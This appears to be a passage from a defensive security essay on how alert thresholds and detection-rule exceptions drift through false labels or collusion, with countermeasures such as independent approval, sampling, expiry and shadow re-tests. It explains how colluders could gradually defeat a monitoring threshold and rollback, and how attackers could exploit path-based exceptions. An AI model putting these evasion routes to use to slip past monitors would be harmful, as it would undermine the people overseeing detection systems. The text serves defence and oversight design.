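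One rule detects a method that ransomware uses just before it encrypts files. It gained 27 exceptions, and 24 are still in force. Maintainers replaced the other three with new spellings of similar exceptions. In October 2022, a maintainer made the rule ignore every program in the "Program Files" folders and left a comment telling users to replace the exception with the specific programs they use. The exception was unchanged three and a half years later.

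Many exceptions would also be easy for an attacker to use. Of 5,336 exceptions based on a file's name or location, 64.1% would cover a program that a user without administrator rights could create by choosing the right filename. For example, a rule might ignore any file whose path ends in "Windows\System32\csrss.exe". An attacker could recreate those folders inside a temporary directory and put malicious software there under that name.

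| Who can create a matching file | Exception for a specific file | Exception for a whole folder or broad pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Any user | 50.5% | 12.3% |
| Only someone with privileged access | 18.4% | 13.3% |

The other 5.5% fit none of these groups. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran would review the 12.3% first.

The study examines honest maintainers and the text of rules, so it doesn't measure how well an approver resists colluders or how numerical thresholds drift. SigmaHQ is also a shared collection, not a working security centre, and without a comparison group the study can't show how many bad changes human review prevented. But it shows that changes made by people who know the system can still add up to fewer alerts. An approver who judges each threshold increase separately could allow the same, and would have no reason to notice if some of the complaints were false.

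### Who should approve, and on what evidence

The approver should not be someone who supplied the labels or the person the alerts bother most. ClinGuard divides the work among independent clinicians who judge the cases, an owner who picks the threshold and a board that approves it. A security centre with nine staff can't separate the roles so strictly, but it could exchange samples with another team. Approval should also require a separate login, so that an attacker who has taken over one account can't both supply the labels and approve the result.

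An approver can also examine the alerts that a change would remove. If the threshold rises from 0.60 to 0.62, only alerts that score between the two values disappear. If the approver draws 20 of these at random and independent reviewers find that all 20 are false alarms, then at 95% confidence no more than about 14% of the alerts in that range are real. A single real attack in the sample would be a strong reason to refuse the change, whatever the weekly complaint rate. This check needs fewer labels than the 77 in the worked example because it doesn't test whether the whole stream of alerts has become noisier.

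The approver should sample alerts from the whole range between the last independently verified threshold and the proposed one, because each small step can look harmless. After eight increases of 0.02 from a verified threshold of 0.60, the sample should include alerts that score between 0.60 and 0.76, not only those between 0.74 and 0.76. Sampling only the latest step would have the same weakness as Gmail's side-by-side comparison of classifiers, which can miss a slow drift.

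A random sample of alerts will rarely contain an attack if attacks are very rare. In Yang and colleagues' data, about one alert in 10,000 was connected to a successful attack. At that rate, reviewers would have to examine about 30,000 alerts for a 95% chance of seeing one. The team therefore also needs to replay known attacks. Wu and colleagues let ClinGuard adopt a new rule only after the rule passes three sets of stored cases: those it must catch, those it must let pass and those where the data are too incomplete to decide. A threshold that misses any case in the first set should not go into service, however many people have called the alerts false. Like the reference set for spam filters, these cases cover only attacks that someone thought to include.

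An approver who is given good evidence may still stop checking it closely. ClinGuard raises an alarm if its checks start approving every action and no policy has recently changed. An operator could monitor human approvers in the same way, and could occasionally submit a proposal based on labels it knows to be false to see whether they reject it.

### Expiry dates, rollback and scheduled re-tests

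Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose that each exception should carry an expiry or review date, so that someone has to decide whether to keep it. The same rule would suit thresholds. For example, an increase would lapse after 13 weeks and the threshold would return to its last verified value, unless someone renewed the increase on fresh evidence. The three colluders in the worked example would then have to start again every 13 weeks, and the drift would peak at about 0.09 on average instead of reaching 0.15 after 26 weeks.

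The expiry has to take effect without anyone acting, since a written reminder did not get the "Program Files" exception narrowed. A reset also brings back alerts that the higher threshold had silenced, so reviewers can label them again. But genuine false alarms return too, and a team that faces a burst of them every quarter may start renewing every increase automatically.

A scheduled re-test in shadow mode avoids that burst. The team runs the old threshold alongside the current one, records what the old one would have flagged, and has reviewers judge a sample of the items the current one silenced. If 5% of the silenced items deserved an alert, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If false labels have lowered the threshold, the team would instead sample the extra alerts and check whether they are worth having.

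A rollback can quickly undo a bad change, but only after someone or something detects it. ANULUM's *Self-Healing Threshold Controller* describes an automatic way to detect bad changes in Director-AI. The controller uses about two-thirds of the labels to find a better threshold, and accepts it only if it makes fewer weighted errors on the rest. Later it compares the new threshold with the previous one on fresh labels, and recommends going back if the new one does worse. As in the proposal route, the operator's own software must apply each change.

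This check is not independent, because the colluders' labels can be in both groups. With the default minimum of 20 labels, the second group contains about seven. Two thresholds treat an answer differently only if its score lies between them. If only one of the seven labelled answers has such a score, its label decides whether the new threshold goes ahead. Colluders who keep labelling can also make a bad threshold pass the later comparison, or force the operator to withdraw a good one.

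The automatic rollback also restores only the previous threshold, so after eight increases of 0.02, it reverses only 0.02 of the total 0.16 increase. The rollback identifier in a proposal should therefore point to settings that someone approved based on independent evidence, even if those settings are several versions old.

A fixed list of permitted thresholds would limit the damage from manipulated feedback. ANULUM's *Adaptive Threshold Learning* describes a Director-AI tool that chooses from such a list and marks each recommendation as needing human approval. The tool can also reject candidates whose error rates exceed either of two limits, but both default to 100%, so they exclude nothing until the operator lowers them.

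Expiry dates and re-tests also take staff time. Wu and colleagues write that every threshold needs an owner, a review cycle and a decision about when to retire it, and that their framework can record this work but doesn't provide the staff to do it. A team that re-tested 50 thresholds every quarter, using 59 items per threshold, would make 11,800 judgements a year. At two minutes each, that would take about 390 hours, so a small team may have to let fewer thresholds adjust to feedback.
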